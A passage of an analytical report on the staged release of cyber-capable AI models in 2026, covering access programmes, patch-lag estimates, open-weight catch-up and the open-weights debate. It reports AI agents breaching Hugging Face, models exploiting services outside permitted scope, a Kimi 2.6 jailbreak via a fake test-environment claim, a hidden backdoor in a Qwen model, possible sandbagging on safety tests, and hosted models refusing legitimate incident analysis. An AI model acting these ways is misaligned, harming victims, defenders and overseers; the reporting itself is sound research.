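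OpenAI also added identity and account-security requirements. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which cites the news site CyberScoop, the system checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. OpenAI watches for signs that the model itself is breaking rules.

Checking the customer does not remove that second risk, because a model could attack the wrong computer even if an honest tester gave it a legitimate task. GPT-6 Cyber's training therefore included a simulation modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's tests, the model avoided exploiting services outside the permitted area 99.93 percent of the time, compared with 94.49 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. That is about one failure in 1,400 tests, down from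 about one in 18. OpenAI recorded no failures when it added a deployment prompt. A customer's network may have less obvious boundaries than a test, so vetted users still need to isolate the model and review its actions.

The released figures suggest that GPT-6 Cyber is more skilled than GPT-6 Astra and refuses fewer requests. It scored 40.3 percent on a test of finding weaknesses in websites, compared with Astra's 32 percent. On another test, which required attacks over a network, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent of the tasks, while Astra with Daybreak Blue refused them all. The second result is weak evidence of which model is more skilled, but it matters to a customer who needs the work done.

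OpenAI also worked with Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, to test the model in a mock power plant. The model found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages data for protective relays, the devices that disconnect faulty electrical equipment. An attacker could use the flaws to learn when the plant's circuit breakers would open. OpenAI said it refined the model's safeguards after the tests.

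### Do the limits weaken defenders?

Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the refusals removed. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

OpenAI replies that Blue serves most defensive work and that people who need more can apply for Red. Its own test results, published in August, give this some support. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber at turning known browser flaws into working attacks within the standard limit on steps, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed more steps. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on a test of finding flaws and writing useful reports about them. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes putting too little detail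 in its reports. The tests in which Blue did worst mostly measured advanced attacks that many defenders never need to carry out.

The researchers are right about a narrower group of tasks. Blue will often refuse to help a defender find out whether an intruder could combine several flaws to take over a whole system. The defender must then wait for approval to use Red, while an attacker with an unrestricted model needs no approval. How much the delay matters depends on how capable the attacker's model is.

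### Small and foreign defenders

Small organisations face obstacles even if the rules allow them to apply. GPT-6 Cyber costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, according to C5N's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6 Cyber, una inteligencia artificial capaz de hallar fallas críticas*. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's search for flaws in the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million. A water utility would have much less code to examine, but it would also need someone to check the findings and install the fixes.

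OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical assistance. The subsidised access lasts six months and is meant for local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks and nonprofits, among others. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

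Small organisations can also benefit through companies that already have access. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes a partner programme that lets security vendors use a restricted OpenAI model in the products and services they sell. This is probably the most practical route for the water utility, because the utility would not have to hire specialists or guard an account with dangerous capabilities. But a six-month subsidy will not pay for years of maintenance, and a security company may not seek out customers with little money.

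Foreign defenders may have trouble getting access because of where they work. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risks that someone will divert the capability or that a government could compel the applicant to provide access. These concerns are reasonable, but an applicant such as a hospital cannot change its country's laws. After export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, Anthropic restored it for a set of American organisations with the United States government's approval.

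Both companies serve defenders abroad. Anthropic's members are in more than fifteen countries, and OpenAI has partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the institutions of the European Union. A repair to a browser or an operating system also protects users in countries that have no access to the model. But it does not fix software that a foreign bank wrote for itself or reveal a badly configured server on the bank's network.

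### The cost of being watched

A defender's requests can contain private source code, network maps and details of unpatched flaws. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring. This helps it detect customers who misuse the model, but it also gives intruders another store of secrets to steal.

Anthropic allows some organisations to use the programme without data retention. It also plans to offer Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let eligible customers keep the data in storage they control while automated monitoring continues. Until then, customers without an exemption must accept retention or do without the restricted capabilities. OpenAI lets Daybreak customers opt out of training on their data, but this does not exempt them from monitoring.

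Monitoring also can't easily distinguish a tester from a criminal. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme to the "know your customer" checks that banks use against financial crime. Banks look for departures from a customer's normal behaviour, but a penetration tester's normal work mostly looks malicious. Helton is unsure whether Anthropic's motive is safety or protection from legal liability. It could well be both, and a company worried about liability has a reason to block too much. Anthropic warns that even approved users may find legitimate work blocked while it refines its safeguards.

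### Who chooses the defenders?

Defenders who get a model early can also gain a business advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security services, were among Glasswing's first partners and could use Mythos Preview before most of their competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which offer Anthropic's models through their cloud services, were also partners. Anthropic was therefore choosing among companies with which it had commercial ties, though this does not prove favouritism.

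The best defence of the choice is that these companies protect many other people. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, the benefit extends far beyond Microsoft. This argument is strong for companies that maintain widely used software, but weaker for a security vendor, whose improved service mainly helps its own customers, though those may include hospitals and power companies.

The early members also kept some of their advantage when Anthropic opened its programme to more applicants, because it moved them to Specialized Access without requiring new approval for current models. New applicants to that tier must prove they are authorised to test systems of national importance and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access.

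Developers currently decide who gets access to their restricted models, although OpenAI has argued that advanced defensive capabilities should not be concentrated in a few hands, and Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects such as Glasswing. Published criteria make the developers' decisions easier to predict, but leave room for judgement. Anthropic, for example, is more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A rejected applicant can reapply to Anthropic after seven days, but Anthropic will also decide the second application.

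## How much time does a staged release buy?

A staged release gives defenders a head start, during which they can use the restricted model to find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. The value of the head start depends on how long it lasts and how quickly defenders make repairs. A six-month head start helps a software company that fixes its flaws within weeks far more than a hospital that updates its equipment once a year.

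### A simple model

Suppose defenders know about every flaw on the first day, and the number of unrepaired flaws halves every h months. After a lag of L months, the share still unrepaired is:

share remaining = 2^(−L/h)

| Time for unrepaired flaws to halve | Share left after 4 months | Share left after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 25% | 9% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% |

Only the ratio of L to h matters in this model, so doubling the speed of repair helps as much as doubling the lag. A developer has little control over how fast its rivals work, but it can pay for people to check findings and write fixes.

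The numbers are illustrative, and the assumptions behind them mostly favour the defenders. One assumption is that defenders know about every flaw at the start, which is never true in practice. If they miss a share m of the flaws, the share remaining becomes m + (1 − m) × 2^(−L/h). With a halving time h of two months and a lag L of four months, missing 30 percent of the flaws raises the share remaining from 25 percent to about 48 percent.

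Repair is also unlikely to proceed at a steady rate. Engineers may fix the easy flaws quickly and then slow down, or they may speed up as AI tools write more of the patches. If they fix the most dangerous flaws first, the share of flaws still unfixed will overstate the remaining danger.

The formula also treats a flaw as harmless once someone has written a fix, but users must still install it. If installation takes two months, a four-month lag leaves only two months for writing fixes, and half the flaws remain open instead of a quarter. However, the formula underestimates how long defenders have in one respect, because it ignores the time attackers need to find flaws after they obtain a comparable model.

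### How quickly others catch up

The most important lag is between the best closed-weight models and the best open-weight ones, because attackers can run open-weight models without safeguards. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated this lag at about four months for general ability.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the time a staged release buys in cybersecurity in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The low end comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The high end comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one,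 which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and they lack the active defenders a real intruder might face. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

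Two other groups reached similar results. The United States government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills comparable to those of Opus 4.6. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used 291 tasks to estimate a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

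These estimates describe the past and apply only to models that anyone can download. A state could build a comparable model in secret or steal one, and a trailing developer can shorten the lag through distillation. AISI also warned that its estimate did not predict how soon open-weight models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which was one of the largest advances AISI had seen.

### Did GLM-5.3 end the head start?

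Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If GLM-5.3 is comparable to Mythos Preview, the head start lasted just under five months.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it is comparable. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has defended its decision to restrict Mythos Preview, so their claim needs checking against other evidence.

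Anthropic's researchers mainly compared the models on ExploitBench, the test of known browser flaws that OpenAI later used on GPT-6 Astra. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had failed all 100. The researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find several new flaws in a browser component and combine them into an attack that would have exposed the files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page.

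Irregular, the testing company that had examined Astra, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multistage attack scenarios. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The lag may therefore be closer to eight months for long attacks than for single exploits.

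In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that Irregular had planted in open-source code. Code it remembered from training helped it in about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. This could make the model look better at finding flaws than it would be on unfamiliar software. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so it does not necessarily distort comparisons with them.

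By Z.ai's own figures, the leading developers had moved ahead by August. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0 percent for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5, although GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher on a test of finding flaws, with 84.5 percent to Mythos 5's 83.8 percent. Z.ai's ExploitBench scores are much higher than Anthropic's counts of complete exploits and evidently measure something broader.

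Anthropic's claim therefore holds up fairly well for exploits and for Mythos Preview, the April model. Attackers using GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with that model, though not with the best closed models of August. Defenders who joined late had a shorter head start, and those who first got a Mythos model through the three tiers Anthropic introduced in October received it more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were due to become public.

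### Found, reported, fixed and installed

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Glasswing's partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software in about a month. After a flaw is found, it still has to be reported and fixed, and the fix installed, before users are safe from it.

Anthropic (2026) publishes data on the later stages for a separate project that uses Claude models to search open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the early totals for reports and fixes.

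| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Fix installed by users | No count | No count |

Most of the possible flaws never reached a maintainer, mainly because people had to check them first. Six outside security firms reproduce each flaw they receive, judge its severity and write a report. By November they had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94 percent as real. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without this independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

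Maintainers, many of them volunteers, then had to write the fixes. Some asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they needed more time. Anthropic wrote in May that a high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks to patch on average, yet maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported. That average can include only flaws already patched, so it makes repair look faster than it is.

The totals allow a rough estimate of the halving time. If all 629 fixes counted in November were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, about 61 percent of those flaws would still have been open more than five months later, which implies a halving time of about seven and a half months. Some of the fixes were probably for later reports, which would make the true time longer. With a halving time of seven and a half months and a lag of just under five months, about 65 percent of the reported flaws would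 have been open when attackers got GLM-5.3.

This estimate may be too pessimistic because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss the change. The May total may also include duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that several totals fell between October and November after the company removed duplicate and withdrawn findings.

Outside critics doubt the figures for other reasons. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained after the May results that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust claims it would not document. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the dashboard with Anthropic's more detailed public ledger around the start of September and found 421 fixes on the dashboard but only 202 in the ledger.

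Garrity also found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of a set of flaws as high or critical in severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five findings and confirmed one as a security flaw. If Claude often overstates severity, the defenders have achieved less than the number of discoveries suggests, but the unrepaired flaws are also less dangerous than their ratings indicate.

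Organisations that fix their own code can work much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Security, an Anthropic tool for searching their code, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The same lag can therefore be long enough for a browser maker with paid engineers and automatic updates but too short for a small project run by volunteers.

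### What GPT-6 Cyber found later

Seven months after Glasswing began, OpenAI announced that it had found 81 flaws in Firefox with GPT-6 Cyber. Mozilla had already searched the browser with several generations of leading models, including Mythos Preview. A more capable model can therefore find flaws that an earlier one missed, so defenders learn of new flaws while they are still repairing old ones. Attackers with a newer model could also find flaws that defenders missed during their head start.

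Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) says Mozilla has released fixes for many of the 81 flaws. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* says Mozilla has patched them all, but other reports say only that it has begun to release fixes.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber flagged 2,308 potential flaws in the Linux kernel and reproduced 1,726 of them, ITPro reports. It produced working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. OpenAI had sent the maintainers proposed patches for the 304 critical findings and was still working on fixes for the rest, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*. The maintainers must still check that each proposed patch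 works and does not break anything else before it counts as a fix.

The 948 exploits let someone who already has an ordinary account on a computer take full control of it. An outsider would first need another way to get in. Even so, 948 is a large increase over the 166 exploits that GPT-5.6 Sol had produced with the same research tool.

Some signs suggest that repair is speeding up. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on 8 November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, and added that this "sounds lovely if true". But ITPro also cites figures from Google's threat researchers showing that monthly disclosures of flaws had more than doubled since the start of 2026, with a similar rise in the number that attackers were exploiting.

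### GPT-2 as the first test

OpenAI had tried to buy time with a staged release seven years earlier. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could write several paragraphs of plausible text, and withheld the largest version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It released the four versions as follows.

| Date in 2019 | Size of the version released |
|---|---|
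| 14 February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI reported what it and its partners learned between releases. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of the model. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the second largest 6.72, so releasing the largest added little to the risk of deception. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by the time it released the full model.

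OpenAI also built a detector that identified text from the largest version about 95 percent of the time, but warned that this was not accurate enough to rely on alone. The head start produced a partial defence, but nothing as complete as a software patch that removes a flaw.

Other groups replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI finished its staged release. In August 2019, two researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size as the largest GPT-2. They estimated that training it would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also tried to reproduce the model but decided not to publish his version after talking to OpenAI. OpenAI said that August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The public copy appeared about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and less than three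 months before OpenAI released its own largest version.

Critics thought the caution was excessive. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that GPT-2 was a normal step in a fast-moving field and that the publicity was out of proportion. Others objected that withholding the model kept academics from checking OpenAI's results, and that the warnings drew attention to ways to misuse it.

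The lack of observed misuse may mean that the delay worked or that the model was never very dangerous. It is unclear which, because OpenAI had no similar model released without delay for comparison. The small difference in credibility between the two largest versions suggests that the final delay, at least, prevented little harm.

### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

GPT-2 also raised the question of whether openness helps defenders more than secrecy does. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined this question in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Publishing research can help some people cause harm and others prevent it. The balance depends partly on whether attackers would have learned the same thing anyway and whether they can use it. It also depends on whether defenders can turn the knowledge into a protection and how easily that protection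 spreads.

Computer security has often met these conditions. When a researcher reports a software flaw, the maker can usually write a patch and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that the same openness would work in their field. No patch can stop people from believing convincing fake text, for example, and changing millions of readers' habits is much harder than updating a program.

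By this reasoning, a head start is most useful when the model finds problems that defenders can repair and the repairs spread quickly, as with browser flaws. It is less useful for a model that writes persuasive lies, because defenders can use the delay to study the problem but may not find a solution.

Even in software, publishing too early can help attackers more than defenders. Security researchers therefore use coordinated disclosure, telling the people who can repair a flaw before telling the public, usually with a deadline. Anthropic's policy is to publish details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch is available if that comes sooner. Until then, its public ledger withholds the project's name and the type of flaw, but includes a coded fingerprint of each finding so that Anthropic can later prove it had recorded the flaw. Once the maintainer has the report, the ledger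 also shows the finding's status, severity ratings and discovery date.

However, the patch itself can reveal the flaw. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what mistake the change corrected, and write an exploit for computers that still run the old version. In open-source projects, the changed code is often public before most users receive the update. A 45-day delay in publishing the explanation of the flaw does not hide the code that fixes it.

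AI models make this work cheaper. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome and another known flaw. According to Kumari, the model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. A patch gives attackers similar information about where a flaw lies.

A fix can increase the danger for anyone slow to install it. The hacking tool EternalBlue, for instance, caused much of its damage on computers whose owners had not installed an existing patch. If a water utility updates its computers only twice a year, attackers could have months to use an exploit that a model built in a day.

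## When should model weights be published?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers can download them too, which ends any head start the developer has given defenders. Many companies still want developers to keep publishing weights. The dispute intensified in July 2026, after reports that some American officials were considering banning companies in the United States from using Chinese open-weight models.

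### The case for open weights

On 24 July, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared an open letter defending open weights. Lichtenberg (2026) reported 25 signatories that day, including Microsoft and Palantir, and PPC Land counted 77 by 27 July. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which reproduces the letter. The signatories included OpenAI, which keeps its most capable models closed. By signing, they opposed a ban but did not commit to publishing any models.

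The signatories argue that open weights let a start-up or university build on an advanced model without training its own or paying the highest prices for every task. An organisation can use a small, specialised model for routine work and keep expensive models for hard problems. It can also store its data on its own computers and avoid depending on a single supplier.

The letter also argues that open weights can improve safety. If a few companies control all the advanced models, each company becomes a single point of failure, and outsiders may not notice when a closed model fails or someone misuses it. With open weights, many researchers can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Defenders also need models comparable to those that attackers use. The signatories acknowledge that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace,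 but they want restrictions to address "real and demonstrated harms".

The claims about cost and privacy are the hardest to dispute, because they follow from where the model runs. The claim about inspection is weaker. The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, but nobody can read weights line by line as a programmer reads source code. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes an experiment in which ProjectDiscovery, a security company, hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, using a public dataset and a rented processor. When the altered model encountered its trigger in a coding tool, it leaked the project's passwords and keys. The researchers thought that almost none of the security tools companies use today would detect this. Still, they could run the experiment only because Alibaba had published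 the weights, so it also supports the letter's point about independent research.

### How Hugging Face investigated its own breach

Hugging Face tested the argument about defenders the same month, when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The intruders had left a log of more than 17,000 events. The company wanted AI models to reconstruct the timeline, identify the affected passwords and keys, and separate real damage from decoys. To do this, it had to submit large amounts of real attack code, which the safeguards on hosted models blocked. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

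The team then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that using AI reduced days of analysis to hours. Running the model in-house also kept the attackers' data, and the passwords and keys in it, from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it.

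Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that an open-weight model can help in an emergency, but it doesn't show that developers should publish every new model. GLM-5.2's cyber skills roughly matched those of a closed model from February, and they were enough for the job. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A trusted-access programme might have prevented the refusals if the company had already joined one, but it would still have had to send the stolen credentials to an outside provider.

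Closed weights did not prevent the attack either. The agents ran on OpenAI's models, including at least one the company had not yet released.

### The case against

The main objection to publishing weights is that nobody can undo it. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The original download eventually disappeared, but copies still circulate.

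Users can also get past the safeguards. Retraining can cheaply remove a model's refusals, and sometimes an attacker doesn't need to retrain it. CBS News reports that Mindgard, a security company, got Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi 2.6 to ignore its restrictions by telling it that it was in a secure test environment. The model then gave instructions for making bombs and the nerve agent sarin. The exercise took a week. People trick closed models in similar ways, but the developer can block a trick for all users once it learns of it. Mindgard told Moonshot about the problem and had received no reply when CBS News published its report. Even if Moonshot fixed its own service, the fix would not reach the copies that people already had.

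Microsoft and Nvidia, both early signatories of the letter, acknowledge in joint guidance for businesses that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights, Help Net Security reports. They recommend that organisations running open-weight models add their own filters, monitoring and access limits, but an attacker has no reason to do so.

A developer also can't watch or ban people who run its model on their own computers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes five cases of researchers who had used Claude for advanced biology that could help with weapons as well as medicine, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Anthropic, which hosts Claude, banned their accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards.

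In one case in May, a scientist asked Claude for help with a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause months of severe pain. The proposed work was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Such research can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also produce a more dangerous virus. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic was unsure what the researchers in these cases intended, but said they had evaded its ban on users from certain regions and disguised the purpose of their work.

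Anthropic may therefore have stopped a weapons programme or interrupted legitimate research by people who broke its rules. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Anthropic did not name the researchers, their institutions or the biological agents.

Hosts ban many users. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year, for violations of all kinds. But a ban achieves less if the user can switch to an open-weight model that is nearly as good. Publishing a capable model's weights therefore weakens the safeguards of developers that keep theirs closed.

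### Amodei's answer to the letter

Anthropic did not sign the letter, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. On 27 July, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good".

Amodei's greatest concern was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. Such a government could keep its best model secret, so a rule about published weights would not help. His second concern was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open weights might be riskier than closed ones for such attacks, but he saw no benefit in banning American businesses from using them, because the attackers are unlikely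 to be legitimate American businesses.

He proposed controls on advanced chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. He added that the tests would work only if they were global, and that China might cooperate against biological weapons because they threaten it too.

Amodei agreed with the signatories about access, customer control and, at least for some uses, competition. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared that a capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

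Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia and the cloud companies that signed sell the computing that open-weight models need. They disagree mainly about when to restrict a model. The signatories want to see real harm first, whereas Amodei wants tests before release. For open weights, Amodei has the better argument, because by the time harm appears, the developer can no longer withdraw the model. But his proposal depends on tests that reliably detect dangerous abilities, and a model could pass them by deliberately underperforming.

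### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, owes much of its popularity to open weights. On 3 December 2026 it published a summary of a new policy under which it might withhold the weights of its most capable models. Chinese developers had rarely published safety results before. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that nine leading Chinese companies had published safety test results for only 3.6 percent of 857 models.

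DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. It assigns each model a separate level in each area, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model with an unremarkable overall ranking can therefore face the strictest rules because of one dangerous skill. The table follows IT之家's Chinese news report, *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*.

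| Level | The model's ability in the risk area | Conditions for release | Extra conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may offer it as a service | None |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict measures to reduce risk, explicit approval | Tests without safeguards; DeepSeek must consider a staged release |
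| L3 | Equal to or above the global frontier | Red-line analysis | Proof of a sufficient safety margin, with an internal record |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) explains that the safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after precautions. If DeepSeek cannot show a sufficient margin, it may delay the release, release another version instead, or limit particular abilities, according to Inc. Russia.

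DeepSeek assesses its hosted service separately from the downloadable weights, so approval for one does not authorise the other. If a model reaches L3 for cyberattacks, DeepSeek could offer it through its website but never publish the weights. Customers who must keep their data in-house would then have to use another company's open-weight model.

If DeepSeek may publish a model's weights, it must also test the model without the filters that protect its hosted service. These tests may still underestimate the danger unless the testers retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, as OpenAI's framework calls for.

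The policy leaves the most important decisions to DeepSeek's judgement. The company says its red lines rest mainly on expert opinion and on an international discussion that is still developing. It also has to decide what margin is "sufficient", and there is no obvious unit for measuring it. Testers can count successful cyberattacks, but they would find it much harder to measure how far a model is from manipulating people on a dangerous scale. DeepSeek keeps the record of the margin internally, so outsiders may be unable to check its reasoning.

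DeepSeek also chooses which models and tests to use for comparison. Its levels rank a model against others, so the same ability can fall from L3 to L1 as rivals improve. OpenAI's thresholds are instead based on what a model can do, such as breaking into hardened systems without help.

### Can a developer remove the dangerous ability first?

A developer could avoid choosing between publishing and withholding a model by removing its dangerous abilities before release. The Bulgarian report says that Alibaba and Tencent had already released advanced models with a reduced ability to help with cyberattacks. It does not explain how the companies did this, and there appears to be no public test of whether the reduction survives retraining.

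The method matters a great deal, because an attacker can undo a learned refusal more easily than supply knowledge that the model never acquired.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model is probably harder in cybersecurity than in biology. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still produce a good general model, but a model needs much of the same knowledge to repair a software flaw as to exploit one. An attacker who wants to restore a model's ability to write exploits can also measure progress easily, because a program can check automatically whether an exploit works. In biology, the attacker would have to do slower laboratory work to check the results.

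In a convincing test, independent experts would receive the reduced model, a set of known exploits and a realistic computing budget, then retrain the model and compare it with the unreduced version. If a few thousand dollars restored most of the lost ability, the reduction would stop casual users but not a criminal group. The developer would have to arrange such a test before release. Amodei's post mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as a possible way to make open-weight models safer, but he presents it only as promising.

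### Marginal risk

Developers often defend a release by arguing that its marginal risk is small, meaning that it adds little to what people can already get. If a stronger model is available to download, withholding a weaker one protects almost nobody and deprives users of its benefits. DeepSeek's L1 rule follows this reasoning.

The comparison can miss some risks even in this simple case. A model may score lower than an existing one but run on much cheaper hardware, which gives more people access to a dangerous ability. If a new model adds little risk because people already have close substitutes, it may also add little benefit, which would weaken the case for publishing it.

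A larger problem arises over a series of releases. Suppose the best open-weight model succeeds at 10 percent of a fixed set of attack tasks. Six developers then publish models, each scoring four percentage points higher than the one before.

| Release | Success rate | Gain over the previous model | Gain over the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Second | 18% | 4 points | 8 points |
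| Third | 22% | 4 points | 12 points |
| Fourth | 26% | 4 points | 16 points |
| Fifth | 30% | 4 points | 20 points |
| Sixth | 34% | 4 points | 24 points |

A rule that permits any gain of less than five points over the previous model would allow all six releases, although together they more than triple the success rate. In general, if each release may add as much as ε, n releases may add as much as n × ε, so the total has no limit. A rule that caps the total gain over the starting success rate at 15 points would stop the fourth release.

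The same increase in a test score may not increase danger by the same amount. GLM-5.3 scored only four points higher than GLM-5.2 on Anthropic's harder exploit test, but GLM-5.2 had scored zero. An attacker who could not do something before may now be able to do it by trying often enough.

DeepSeek's levels have the same weakness as the five-point rule. If the company always stays a few months behind the leading closed models, none of its models will reach L3, however dangerous they become. At L2, the red-line analysis gives some protection as long as the red lines don't change. At L1, the policy compares a model only with models people can already download, so one careless release by any developer lowers the standard for all later releases.

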